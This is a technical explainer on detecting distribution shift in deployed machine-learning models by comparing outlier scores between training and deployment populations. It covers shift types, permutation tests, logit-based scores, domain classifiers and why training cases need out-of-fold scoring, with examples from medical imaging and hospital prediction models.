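# Detecting distribution shift by comparing outlier scores between training and deployment populations

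## What is being compared, and what counts as a shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train a machine-learning model, its *training population*, and the cases the model is later used on, its *deployment population*. One way to look for a shift is to give every case an *outlier score*, a number that is higher when the case is more unusual or the model's answer is less certain, and then check whether deployment cases score higher than training cases. This method is appealing mainly because it doesn't require labels (correct answers) for the new cases, which users of a model usually lack.

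In the standard example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from others. A network trained on Mount Sinai Hospital data ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 80% of the time on new Mount Sinai patients, 72% of the time at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and 76% of the time in Indiana University's hospital network. The drop at Indiana was not statistically significant, but Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, and its confidence interval (67% to 84%) includes both of the other figures.

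The severity of such a drop depends on the metric. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis of intensive-care models, found milder losses at new hospitals than earlier work had suggested. But in one sepsis competition it discusses, the models ranked patients almost as well at a new hospital as before, yet their predictions scored worse than making no predictions when timeliness was taken into account.

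Zech and colleagues could measure the drop because they had labels from all three places. If NIH had instead installed the Mount Sinai model and confirmed its diagnoses by chart review some months later, it would have had the X-rays and the model's outputs during those months but no way to compute accuracy. Labels are often delayed, costly or missing after deployment, according to Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

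### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the input (the X-ray, the blood results) and y for the label (ill or well). The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Each kind of shift changes one factor.

- **Covariate shift** changes P(x), the mix of inputs, and leaves P(y | x) alone. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model that learned from younger patients and then meets older ones.
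- **Label shift** changes P(y), the class proportions, and leaves P(x | y) alone. In flu season more patients have flu, and flu looks the way it always did.
- **Concept shift** changes P(y | x), the relation of label to input. When doctors replaced one definition of sepsis with another, the same patient could carry a different label.

An invented hospital with 800 patients, described only by age, shows the three side by side.

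| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Ill, under 65 | Ill, 65 and over | Ill overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training population | 500 | 300 | 50 (10%) | 150 (50%) | 25% |
| Covariate shift | 300 | 500 | 30 (10%) | 250 (50%) | 35% |
| Label shift | 400 | 400 | 100 (25%) | 300 (75%) | 50% |
| Concept shift | 500 | 300 | 150 (30%) | 150 (50%) | 37.5% |

All three shifts raise the share of ill patients, so you cannot distinguish them by that share alone. Under label shift, three quarters of ill patients and one quarter of well patients are 65 or over, as in training, but the risk of illness at each age is higher. The names of the shifts are therefore a better guide to what stays fixed than to what changes.

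Under the concept shift, the ages have the same distribution as in training. If a fixed model computes its score from the input alone, the scores will also have the same distribution, so comparing them cannot detect the change. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) leaves concept shift out of its experiments because detecting it requires labels from the deployment population.

Real shifts rarely fit just one type. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, but label shift alone could not have lowered the ranking figure from 80% to 72%. That figure compares one ill patient with one well patient at a time, and a pure label shift changes only the relative sizes of the two groups. Something else lowered it, perhaps differences in the patients or equipment, or the different software used to extract labels from each site's radiology reports. Butler and colleagues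 think most shifts in healthcare are mixed.

They also describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs differ, assume covariate shift, and reweight the data, but this doesn't help. The two hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient produces different readings, and the remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. Investigators can't tell which kind of shift has occurred just by seeing that the inputs differ.

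### One odd case, or a population that has moved

The same outlier scores can be used to flag a single case or to decide whether a whole population has shifted. A single case might be flagged, for instance, so that a doctor looks at it before anyone acts on the model's answer. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test on a sample of one, which flags the case if its score falls on the wrong side of a chosen threshold. To detect a population shift, one scores every case in a window of reference cases and a window of new ones, then compares the two sets of scores, as in *Combine and Conquer* (2024).

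A corrupted X-ray can be wildly unusual in a population that has not changed at all. The reverse also happens. Suppose that outlier scores fall into three bands:

| Outlier score | Training cases | Deployment cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 20 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 |
| High | 20 | 50 |

The population has shifted considerably, because the share of cases with high outlier scores rises from 20% in training to 50% in deployment. But no individual deployment case is unusual, since some training cases score just as high, and a threshold set above the high band would never flag anything.

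*One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection* (2013) uses test data in which each group holds about 300 points drawn from the same four ordinary topics. The anomalous groups differ from the 47 normal ones only in the proportion of each topic, so inspecting points one by one would not reveal them.

Population tests have this ability, but they need more cases. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated many shifts in two collections of small images and tried to detect them from a classifier's outputs. They detected 19% of the shifts with 10 deployment cases, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. When the shift affected only a tenth of the cases, they detected 66% even with 10,000, and they suggest that outlier detection may suit that situation better. They also say that their tests cannot decide whether a given case is an outlier.

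The choice of time window also affects whether a shift is detected. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they took the COVID-19 period as a whole, but with a rolling 14-day window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

### Testing whether two sets of scores differ

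Even samples from the same population usually differ somewhat by chance. A *two-sample test* checks whether the difference between two samples is larger than chance would readily produce. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that training and deployment scores come from the same distribution, and uses a statistic to measure how far apart the samples are.

A convenient statistic comes from the *ROC curve*. The curve shows the share of training cases scoring above a threshold on the horizontal axis and the share of deployment cases above it on the vertical axis, as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. In the banded example, the curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) to (1, 1). If the two sets of scores had the same distribution, it would follow the diagonal.

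The area under this curve, the *AUC*, is the chance that a random deployment case scores higher than a random training case, with ties counting one half. For the bands above, the deployment case scores higher in 55% of pairs and ties in 29%, so the AUC is 0.55 + 0.145 = 0.695. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher.

A high AUC means something different here than readers may be used to from medicine. The 80% that Zech and colleagues found is an AUC for distinguishing ill patients from well ones, where a higher value means the model performs better. When the AUC compares deployment cases with training cases, a higher value means that the deployment cases look more like outliers.

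A *permutation test* can assess whether an AUC of 0.695 is more than chance. Under the null hypothesis, the labels "training" and "deployment" are arbitrary and the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning their joint distribution stays the same when the cases are reordered. The test repeatedly reassigns the labels at random and recomputes the AUC. These AUCs are used to estimate the *p-value*, which is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one.

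With ten cases from each population, in the proportions of the table, there are 184,756 ways to assign the ten deployment labels among the twenty cases, and 17,702 of them give an AUC of 0.695 or more. The p-value is therefore 0.096, which most people would consider weak evidence. With a hundred cases from each population in the same proportions, the p-value drops below one in a million.

Large samples have too many arrangements to list, so software draws m random shuffles and counts the number b that reach the observed value. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using b/m as the p-value produces too many false alarms, and that (b + 1)/(m + 1) avoids this. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the observed AUC, the p-value is 0.001 rather than zero.

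*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of p-values are widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training. One mistake is to assume that a significant result means a large effect. With 10,000 cases in each population, an AUC of 0.52 yields a p-value below one in a million, even though a random deployment case outscores a random training case only about 52% of the time.

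Another mistake is to forget that a test can produce a small p-value even when the null hypothesis is true. When nothing has changed, about one test in twenty gives a p-value below 0.05, so a hospital that tested daily at that level could expect about 18 false alarms a year. The first example in the documentation of samesame, a Python package for these comparisons, contains this mistake. It draws 600 "training" scores and 600 "deployment" scores from the same normal distribution. A test for any difference gives p = 0.036, and the documentation wrongly states that the distributions are not identical.

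A test can also check for shift in only one direction. Many two-sample tests react to any difference, including one where the new cases are *more* typical than the old. D-SOS, the main test in later sections, tests only whether deployment scores are worse. Kamulete (2022) introduced it in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*.

### Confidence and calibration

Many outlier scores come from a model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer. We can take that probability at face value if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that among all the cases where its confidence is c, it is right a proportion c of the time. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten cases with confidence 0.7, where getting seven right fits the definition but getting four right does not.

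If a model is calibrated on a population, its mean confidence equals its accuracy on that population. The *calibration gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a model with mean confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.72 has a gap of 0.08.

Calibration depends on both the model and the population, so a model that is well calibrated on one population may be poorly calibrated on another. Zech and colleagues compared predicted pneumonia risks with observed rates at each site. The slope of that relation, which should be 1, was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai model predicted risks for NIH patients and 10.4 when the NIH model predicted risks for Mount Sinai patients.

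### The procedure, and what a positive result could mean

The whole method takes four steps.

1. Choose an outlier score, one number per case, with higher meaning more unusual or worse.
2. Score the training cases fairly, using models that did not see them during fitting.
3. Score the deployment cases.
4. Test whether the deployment scores are higher than the training scores by more than chance allows.

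A small p-value at the fourth step is evidence that the scores have moved, but the hospital wanted to know whether the model's performance had dropped. Dolin and colleagues write these as separate tests. For a shift in the data, the null hypothesis is that the distributions before and after deployment are equal. For a loss of performance, it is that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ and M₁ are the model's accuracy before and after, and τ is the largest drop the user will tolerate. People use outlier score comparisons as a substitute for the performance test because that test requires labels from the deployment population and the comparisons don't.

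A detected shift does not always reduce a classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and deployed it on photographs from the opposite side. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although the split is supposedly random. The sixes slant a little differently in the two sets. By their own check, that shift was harmless too.

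After one Toronto hospital changed how often it ran certain blood tests, Subasri and colleagues detected a shift in the model's outputs. The model was also worse at separating ill patients from well ones, with an AUC 0.12 lower for patients with respiratory disease. The researchers detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

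Comparing outlier scores can raise an alarm whether or not the model has become less accurate. It is therefore unclear how strongly a loss of accuracy is indicated when deployment cases score as more outlying than training cases.

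## Which outlier score should be compared?

A test on outlier scores can only detect shifts that change the scores. Two populations can differ greatly and still have the same distribution of model confidence, or of distance from the training data. The choice of score therefore determines which shifts the test can detect and what a positive result means.

### Five scores from a classifier's outputs

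Most classifiers with K classes produce K raw numbers called *logits*, z₁ to z_K, and predict the class with the largest one. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The table defines five common scores and gives their values for two cases in a three-class problem.

| Score | Formula | Logits (5, 1, 0.5) | Logits (2, 2.1, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
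| Maximum softmax probability | largest p_k | 0.971 | 0.367 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k | 0.149 | 1.095 |
| MaxLogit | largest z_k | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_k) | −5.03 | −3.10 |
| LogitGap | largest z_k minus the mean of the others | 4.25 | 0.15 |

In the first case, the model assigns class one a much higher probability than the other classes. In the second, it assigns class two only a slightly higher probability than the others, and the entropy is close to its maximum for three classes (log 3, or 1.099). The second case is less certain on all five scores.

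Entropy and energy rise as the model becomes less certain, so they are already outlier scores. The other three are confidence scores and need a minus sign. The sign is easy to get wrong because software packages use different conventions. The samesame documentation page *Logit outlier scores* calls LogitGap and MaxLogit outlier scores, although higher values there mean more confidence. Cleanlab, a Python package for finding problems in datasets, gives the most atypical cases the lowest scores. Without a sign change, a one-sided test on such scores would check whether deployment cases look *less* atypical than training cases.

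The five scores also differ in how they respond to the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the maximum probability and the entropy stay the same. LogitGap doesn't change either, because the 10 cancels. But MaxLogit rises by 10 and energy falls by 10. Those two can therefore detect an input that produces low logits for every class, which the other three miss. They can also change if the differences between the logits stay the same.

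### What LogitGap adds

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed LogitGap for flagging single images of a kind that the classifier never saw in training. The score is the image's top logit minus the average of its other logits. They chose it because they noticed that unfamiliar images tend to have a lower top logit and higher remaining logits. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the top logit averaged 9.02 on CIFAR-10 images and 5.51 on photographs of house numbers, while the other logits averaged −0.12 and 0.84, respectively.

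LogitGap can be computed exactly from the full set of softmax probabilities, as the log of the largest probability minus the mean log of the others, because log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j. The paper's claim that softmax throws away information that LogitGap keeps is therefore not quite right. The information is lost only when we keep the largest probability and discard the rest. The paper illustrates its claim with two sets of logits, (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976), which both have a maximum probability of 0.70. But LogitGap barely separates them either, with values of 1.540 and 1.543.

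With three or more classes, LogitGap and maximum probability can rank cases in opposite orders. Logits of (4, 3.9, −4) give a maximum probability of 0.52 and a LogitGap of 4.05, while (2, 0, 0) gives 0.79 and 2. LogitGap ranks the first case as more certain, even though the model gives two classes nearly equal probability. That ranking may be reasonable for detecting unfamiliar objects, since the image clearly resembles something the model was trained on, but it is a poor guide to whether the model's answer is right.

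A variant of the score averages only over the N largest logits, because most of a thousand classes are irrelevant to any given image and their logits are mostly noise. Liang and colleagues usually set N to 20% of the number of classes. They also tried choosing N using 100 ordinary images and 100 artificial outliers, made by blending the features of two images and, for the larger datasets, adding noise. The top logit doesn't depend on N, so they picked the N at which the average of the runners-up differed most between the ordinary images and the outliers. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes, this gave N = 88. With N = 2, the score is the top logit's lead over the runner-up, and the score for the coin-toss case above drops from 4.05 to 0.1.

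The main experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, with the ImageNet class names as the text. They measured how well each score separated ImageNet photographs from photographs of other things. Further experiments repeated the comparison with the CIFAR-10 network. The table shows averages over three collections of unfamiliar images for CLIP and six for CIFAR-10. The AUC here compares unfamiliar images with familiar ones, so higher is better. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images through.

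| Score | CLIP: AUC | CLIP: miss rate | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 77.2% | 78.8% | 89.8% | 37.2% |
| MaxLogit | 77.0% | 77.5% | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| Energy | 74.8% | 81.6% | 90.0% | 48.3% |
| LogitGap | 79.2% | 75.2% | 90.6% | 34.9% |

In the CLIP experiment, LogitGap does slightly better than the other scores, but even the best score misses three quarters of the unfamiliar images. On a set of sound recordings, LogitGap cut the miss rate from 26.4% to 17.5%, but with a standard network trained on ImageNet its AUC was 84.65%, almost the same as the 84.62% for maximum probability. The researchers also tested covariate shift, using sketches, artworks and unusually hard photographs of the familiar classes. Adding LogitGap to two existing detectors, each tuned on one or four images per class, raised the average AUC by at most 1.3 percentage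 points, and on the artworks it lowered the AUC in three of the four comparisons.

Liang and colleagues also state a theorem that LogitGap's miss rate is no higher than that of maximum probability if the softmax *temperature* τ is above 2(K−1). The temperature divides every logit before the exponential, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The condition never holds for the ordinary softmax, which has τ = 1, and for ImageNet it requires a temperature above 1,998. The proof also assumes logits between −1 and 1. For logits between −A and A, the bound becomes 2A(K−1).

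There is a gap in the proof as well. If λ is the threshold for maximum probability, the last step needs

τ ≥ 2(K−1) · λ / (λ − 1/K)

The extra factor is always greater than 1. Raising the temperature doesn't help, because it pushes every probability, and so λ, towards 1/K, which makes the factor grow about as fast as τ. For logits in the assumed range, no threshold that the softmax can reach satisfies the inequality, so the case for LogitGap rests on the experiments.

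At very high temperatures, LogitGap and the maximum softmax probability rank cases almost identically. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the maximum probability then depends on U₁ − U₂/(2τ), where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the others and U₂ is the average squared gap. U₁ is the same formula as LogitGap, and the U₂ term fades as τ grows, so people who used a softmax with a very high temperature were already computing something close to LogitGap. In that paper's experiments, detection improved with temperature but levelled off above about 100.

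### With two classes, the choice hardly matters

Many deployed models answer a yes-or-no question and output one probability p. To use a logit-based score, one can build two logits from it, logit(p) and logit(1−p), where logit(p) = log[p/(1−p)]. Since logit(1−p) = −logit(p), the larger of the two is |logit(p)| and the smaller is −|logit(p)|. It follows that

- MaxLogit = |logit(p)|
- LogitGap = |logit(p)| − (−|logit(p)|) = 2|logit(p)|
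- maximum probability = max(p, 1−p) = 1 / [1 + exp(−|logit(p)|)]

The scores |logit(p)|, 2|logit(p)| and max(p, 1 − p) all increase as p moves away from 0.5, so they rank cases in the same order. For p = 0.9 they are 2.20, 4.39 and 0.9, and for p = 0.2 they are 1.39, 2.77 and 0.8. The AUC between two populations depends only on the order of the scores, so a permutation test on it gives the same p-value for all three if the shuffles are the same. Entropy and energy also give this order once their signs are set to match.

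The result of a test that compares average scores can depend on the scale of the score. Moving p from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the maximum probability by 0.009 but |logit(p)| by 2.3, so a few extremely confident cases can dominate an average of |logit(p)|.

The equivalence also depends on building the logits from p. A network with two separate outputs could produce logits of (5, 4) for one case and (1, −1) for another. MaxLogit is higher for the first case, while LogitGap and maximum probability are higher for the second. Some models can also output a p of exactly 0 or 1, such as a random forest whose trees all agree. The logits are then infinite, and samesame's LogitGap function raises an error. Using max(p, 1−p) directly avoids the error without losing information.

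### Scores that do not measure confidence

A model can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that several ImageNet classifiers were about as uncertain on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their explanation is that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels to assign, not whether the input belongs to any of them. Other scores are meant to measure the latter more directly.

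**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the average distance from a case to the k training cases closest to it. Cleanlab uses k = 10 by default. A training case is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so we have to leave it out of its own average. This score can pick up a patient unlike any in the training data even if the model gives a confident answer. However, it depends on how we measure distance. Irrelevant features count as much as relevant ones, and changing a feature's units can change which cases are nearest.

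Measuring distance in a network's internal features doesn't necessarily solve this. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had learned features that separate cats from vehicles, and a dog looks much like a cat in those features. A distance score distinguished dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537.

**Isolation forest** scores come from many trees that repeatedly cut the data at random values of random features. Unusual cases end up alone after few cuts. If h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate case x, and c(n) is the number expected in a sample of n, the score is 2^(−h(x)/c(n)), which approaches 1 for extreme outliers. The score tends to be high where training data are sparse. Because each cut uses one feature, the score detects a patient with an extreme blood pressure more easily than one with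 an unusual combination of ordinary readings.

Neither of these scores will raise a one-sided alarm if the new cases are more typical than the old ones. A **domain classifier**, which learns to distinguish training cases from deployment cases, can detect this change. Its score is the estimated probability that a case comes from deployment. With equal numbers of each, the ideal score for a case x is d(x)/[t(x) + d(x)], where t and d are the training and deployment densities.

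Suppose a single measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training. The table gives the AUC for two possible deployment populations, scored by either distance from the training mean or an ideal domain classifier.

| Deployment population | Distance from training mean | Ideal domain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.855 | 0.921 |
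| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.705 |

In the first row both scores rise, but the domain classifier does better because it learns that the shift is upwards, while distance treats low and high values alike. In the second row the new cases cluster near the centre, so by distance they look less unusual than the training cases, and only the domain classifier detects the change in population.

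The domain classifier can be too sensitive, because it can use any difference in the inputs, including a new date format or scanner setting that doesn't affect the model's answers. A high score means that an input is typical of the new population, not necessarily that the model does worse on it.

**Resampling uncertainty** measures how much a prediction would change if the model had been trained on another sample of the same size. It can be estimated by refitting the model on resampled data and taking the standard deviation of its predictions for each case. It is high where the model had little data to learn from, but it can be low for cases that are inherently hard to predict. In the invented hospital from the previous section, 300 training patients were 65 or over and half of them were ill, so the estimated risk of 50% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. With 30,000 such patients,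 the standard error would shrink to 0.3 points, but the maximum probability would still be 0.5 and a prediction for any one patient would still be no better than chance.

More training data can also make this kind of score less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted the last layer of an image classifier to increasingly large samples. As the samples grew, uncertainty about the model's parameters fell, and the model got worse at picking out unfamiliar images.

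**Residuals** measure how wrong a prediction was, for example as one minus the probability the model gave to the true label. They respond to any shift that makes the predictions worse, including concept shift, which the other scores cannot detect. But they require labels, and with labels one can also measure accuracy directly.

### Do these scores agree?

Kamulete tried four of these scores in D-SOS, the one-sided test introduced earlier, on a classic dataset with four measurements of each of 150 iris flowers. The task is to predict which of three species a flower belongs to. The scores were a domain classifier's probability, an isolation forest score, the standard error of a random forest's prediction, and the random forest's prediction error on flowers it had not trained on. Two thirds of the flowers served as training cases and one third as "new" cases.

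When the split was random, the domain classifier gave a p-value of about 0.004, while the other three tests gave little evidence that the new flowers were worse. A random split draws both groups from the same population, so the domain classifier can only have picked up a chance difference between the samples, although Kamulete describes it as a harmless shift of the kind that causes false alarms. A single split can't show how often this would happen.

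In another split, Kamulete put flowers from the densest part of the data into the new group. As expected, the isolation forest detected no problem, because these flowers were unusually typical, but the tests based on prediction error and standard error both indicated that the new group was worse. Two of the species, versicolor and virginica, overlap where flowers are plentiful, so many of the most typical flowers are also among the hardest to classify. The split itself may explain part of the effect, since it left fewer flowers from that region in the training group. Still, a hospital that monitored only distance from its training data could miss an influx of ordinary-looking patients who are hard to diagnose.

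In a larger study, Kamulete used 62 classification datasets from OpenML, a public repository. Kamulete divided each dataset into ten parts, used each part in turn as the new cases, and then repeated the process with a fresh division, giving 20 splits per dataset. Running three versions of the test on every split made 3,720 tests. For each dataset and version, Kamulete estimated the average strength of evidence that the new cases were worse. The estimates allowed for correlation between results from splits of the same dataset, since those splits share cases.

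The study shows how to compare the scores on more than one small example, but its splits were random apart from keeping the class proportions equal, so none of the datasets contained a real change of population. The averages measure how easily an unlucky split of a given dataset can look like a harmful shift. Two scores that agree on these splits may still disagree when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to admit different patients.

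### Why the best single-case detector may not be the best choice

Researchers usually compare these scores on image benchmarks, where the task is to decide whether one image is familiar. The benchmark AUC equals the AUC that a population test would use if every deployment image came from the unfamiliar collection, but the populations that users worry about rarely consist entirely of unfamiliar images.

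Suppose a fraction ε of deployment cases are unfamiliar and the rest resemble the training cases. If a score has a benchmark AUC of a, the AUC between the two populations is 0.5 + ε(a − 0.5). With ε = 0.1, LogitGap's 0.792 in the CLIP experiment becomes 0.529, and the 0.772 for maximum probability becomes 0.527. Maximum probability would need about 16% more cases than LogitGap to detect the shift equally often, which matters little to a hospital that sees thousands of patients.

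Benchmark rankings also depend on the metric. In the CIFAR-10 results, MaxLogit has a miss rate 11 percentage points higher than maximum probability does, but a marginally better AUC. The miss rate is measured at a single threshold, which matters to someone who has to flag individual images. A test on the AUC uses the full range of scores, so MaxLogit would not be at a disadvantage.

Ambiguous images make single outliers hard to detect, but they are less of a problem when we compare populations. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so classifiers are uncertain about them. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores could barely separate these familiar images from unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of around 0.6. The training and deployment populations both contain some ambiguous images, which affect the comparison only if their share changes. If the share rises, the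 model is receiving harder cases, and its user would presumably want to know.

A user with a batch of deployment cases also has information that a single-case detector lacks. Li and colleagues improved a distance score's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in the network's features. They had to look at the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked for one collection made detection worse on others. A user who must judge each case as it arrives can't find the right directions in advance, but one who is comparing populations can find them by training a domain classifier on the batch.

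A score can even do badly on a benchmark for behaviour that a user would want. Li and colleagues took a language model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. On sentences from a different dataset with the same task, uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of the new cases, no better than chance. This is a failure to detect individual new cases. But the model's confidence may have been justified, because it had learned the task and could perhaps still do it. For a user who wants to know whether accuracy has dropped, flagging these cases might have been a mistake.

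The ranking of scores also changes from model to model. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 20 scores on two types of image classifier. Which scores best detected unfamiliar images depended more on what the network had learned than on the design of the score. For detecting misclassified images, simple scores based on the predicted probabilities did best on both types. Maximum probability is therefore a sensible default when the concern is lost accuracy and labels are missing. A distance score or a domain classifier is a useful addition if confident answers to unfamiliar inputs would be dangerous.

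It is best to choose the scores before looking at the results. When nothing has changed, three independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will produce at least one false alarm 14% of the time. Trying many scores and reporting the most striking one raises that rate further.

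## Why must training points be scored by models that did not see them?

Fitting a model pulls its predictions towards the labels of its training cases, so the model is usually more confident on those cases than on new ones from the same population. If we score the training cases with a model fitted to them, deployment cases will tend to look more like outliers even when the population has not changed.

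### A fall in confidence when nothing has changed

Suppose the outlier score is the distance to the nearest training case, and we forget to exclude each training case from its own neighbours. Every training case then scores zero, while a new case almost always scores above zero, so the AUC is 1. With ten cases in each group, the p-value is 1 in 184,756, the lowest possible, even though both groups come from the same population.

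Averaging over ten neighbours reduces the error but doesn't remove it. For evenly spread data in one dimension, the distance from a case to its kth nearest neighbour is roughly proportional to k, so counting the case itself as one of the ten lowers its average distance by 18%.

Software doesn't always prevent this mistake. With its default settings, Cleanlab doesn't count a training case as its own neighbour if you fit and score in one step, but it does if you fit first and then pass the same cases to the scoring function. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has a similar problem with its local outlier factor, a score based on how isolated a case is compared with its neighbours. Its example code includes a warning not to score the training set with the fitted detector because the results would be wrong.

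Confidence scores have the same problem. A *random forest* averages the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a *bootstrap sample* of n cases drawn with replacement from the n training cases. Each case appears in about 63.2% of the samples. A fully grown tree reproduces the label of every case in its sample, as long as no two cases have identical inputs. So if a share q of the trees that did not see a case vote for its true label, the forest gives that label a probability of about 0.632 + 0.368q.

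The table applies this formula to five invented training patients.

| Patient | q | Confidence of trees grown without the patient | Confidence of the whole forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Suppose that five deployment patients are just like these, so the forest's confidence in them is 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90. Their mean confidence is 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the training patients scored by the whole forest. If we pair each deployment patient with each training patient, the deployment patient has the lower confidence in 16 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.64. With a hundred patients from each population in these proportions, the p-value is about 0.0003. If we instead score each training patient using only the trees grown without that patient,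 the AUC is 0.5.

The bias doesn't affect every case in the same way. For patient E, the trees grown without E are confidently wrong, but the other trees outvote them, so the whole forest is less certain.

Real forests can differ just as much. In *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting*, a forest's AUC for picking out aggressive patients was 0.94 on its own training cases and 0.60 when each patient was scored only by trees grown without that patient. *Establishment and Validation of a Model of Indwelling Nasogastric Tube in Patients*, a study of feeding tubes after stroke, reports an AUC of 1.000 on the training cases, 0.850 in cross-validation and 0.853 on separate test cases. These AUCs measure how well the forests predict labels, but a forest gets such high AUCs on its training cases by moving its predicted probabilities for them towards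 the correct labels, which usually raises its confidence too.

The size of the bias depends on the model. *Membership inference attacks* use the same bias to try to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes a range, from models that become much less uncertain about their training cases to models whose uncertainty barely changes. Five GPT-2 language models were close to the second extreme.

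*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that even models with no obvious overfitting leak information about a small subset of their training cases, often outliers within their class. Scoring those cases with the model that trained on them could therefore shrink the scores that should be highest, and D-SOS gives high scores the most weight.

In *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the manual for dsos (the R package that implements D-SOS), Kamulete writes: "The mismatch – in-sample versus out-of-sample scores – voids the test validity."

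### Four ways to score the training population

The simplest remedy is a **held-out reference set**. The analyst sets some training cases aside, fits the model on the rest, and uses only the held-out cases as the reference. The fitted model then does not depend on any case it scores. If the training and deployment populations are the same and the cases are independent, the held-out and deployment scores are exchangeable, as a permutation test requires. Kamulete recommends this fix.

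Holding out training points leaves fewer cases for fitting and for comparison. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 training patients, holds out 200 of them, and compares those with 1,000 deployment patients. If nothing has changed, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.022 around 0.5. With all 1,000 training patients as the reference, it would be 0.013. The 200 held-out patients account for about five sixths of the chance variation, so if the hospital reuses them every week, an unlucky reference set can cause false alarms week after week.

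**K-fold scoring** uses every training case as a reference:

1. Divide the training cases into K groups, called folds.
2. Fit a model on all the folds except one.
3. Score the cases in the remaining fold with that model.
4. Repeat until every fold has scores.

These are *out-of-fold* scores. They cost K extra fits, and each fold model has only (K − 1)/K of the data to learn from.

**Leave-one-out scoring** makes every case its own fold, so we fit n models, each on all the cases but one. This is easy for nearest-neighbour distance, where we just skip the case itself, but impractical for a large neural network.

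**Out-of-bag scoring** scores each training case by averaging only the random-forest trees whose bootstrap samples missed it. Each sample misses a given case with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 36.8%. *Projected random forests and conformal prediction of circular data* (2024) uses such scores in place of a separate held-out set. With 1,000 training cases and a forest of 500 trees, refitting the forest without each case in turn would take 500,000 trees, while out-of-bag scoring uses only the original 500. It works only for models that average many fits to resampled data.

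| Method | Extra fits | Data behind each training score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | None | Everything not held out | Fewer cases to fit and compare |
| K-fold | K | (K − 1)/K of the cases | Fold models differ from the deployed one |
| Leave-one-out | n | All cases but one | Very slow for most models |
| Out-of-bag | None | Bootstrap samples without the case | Needs a bagged model |

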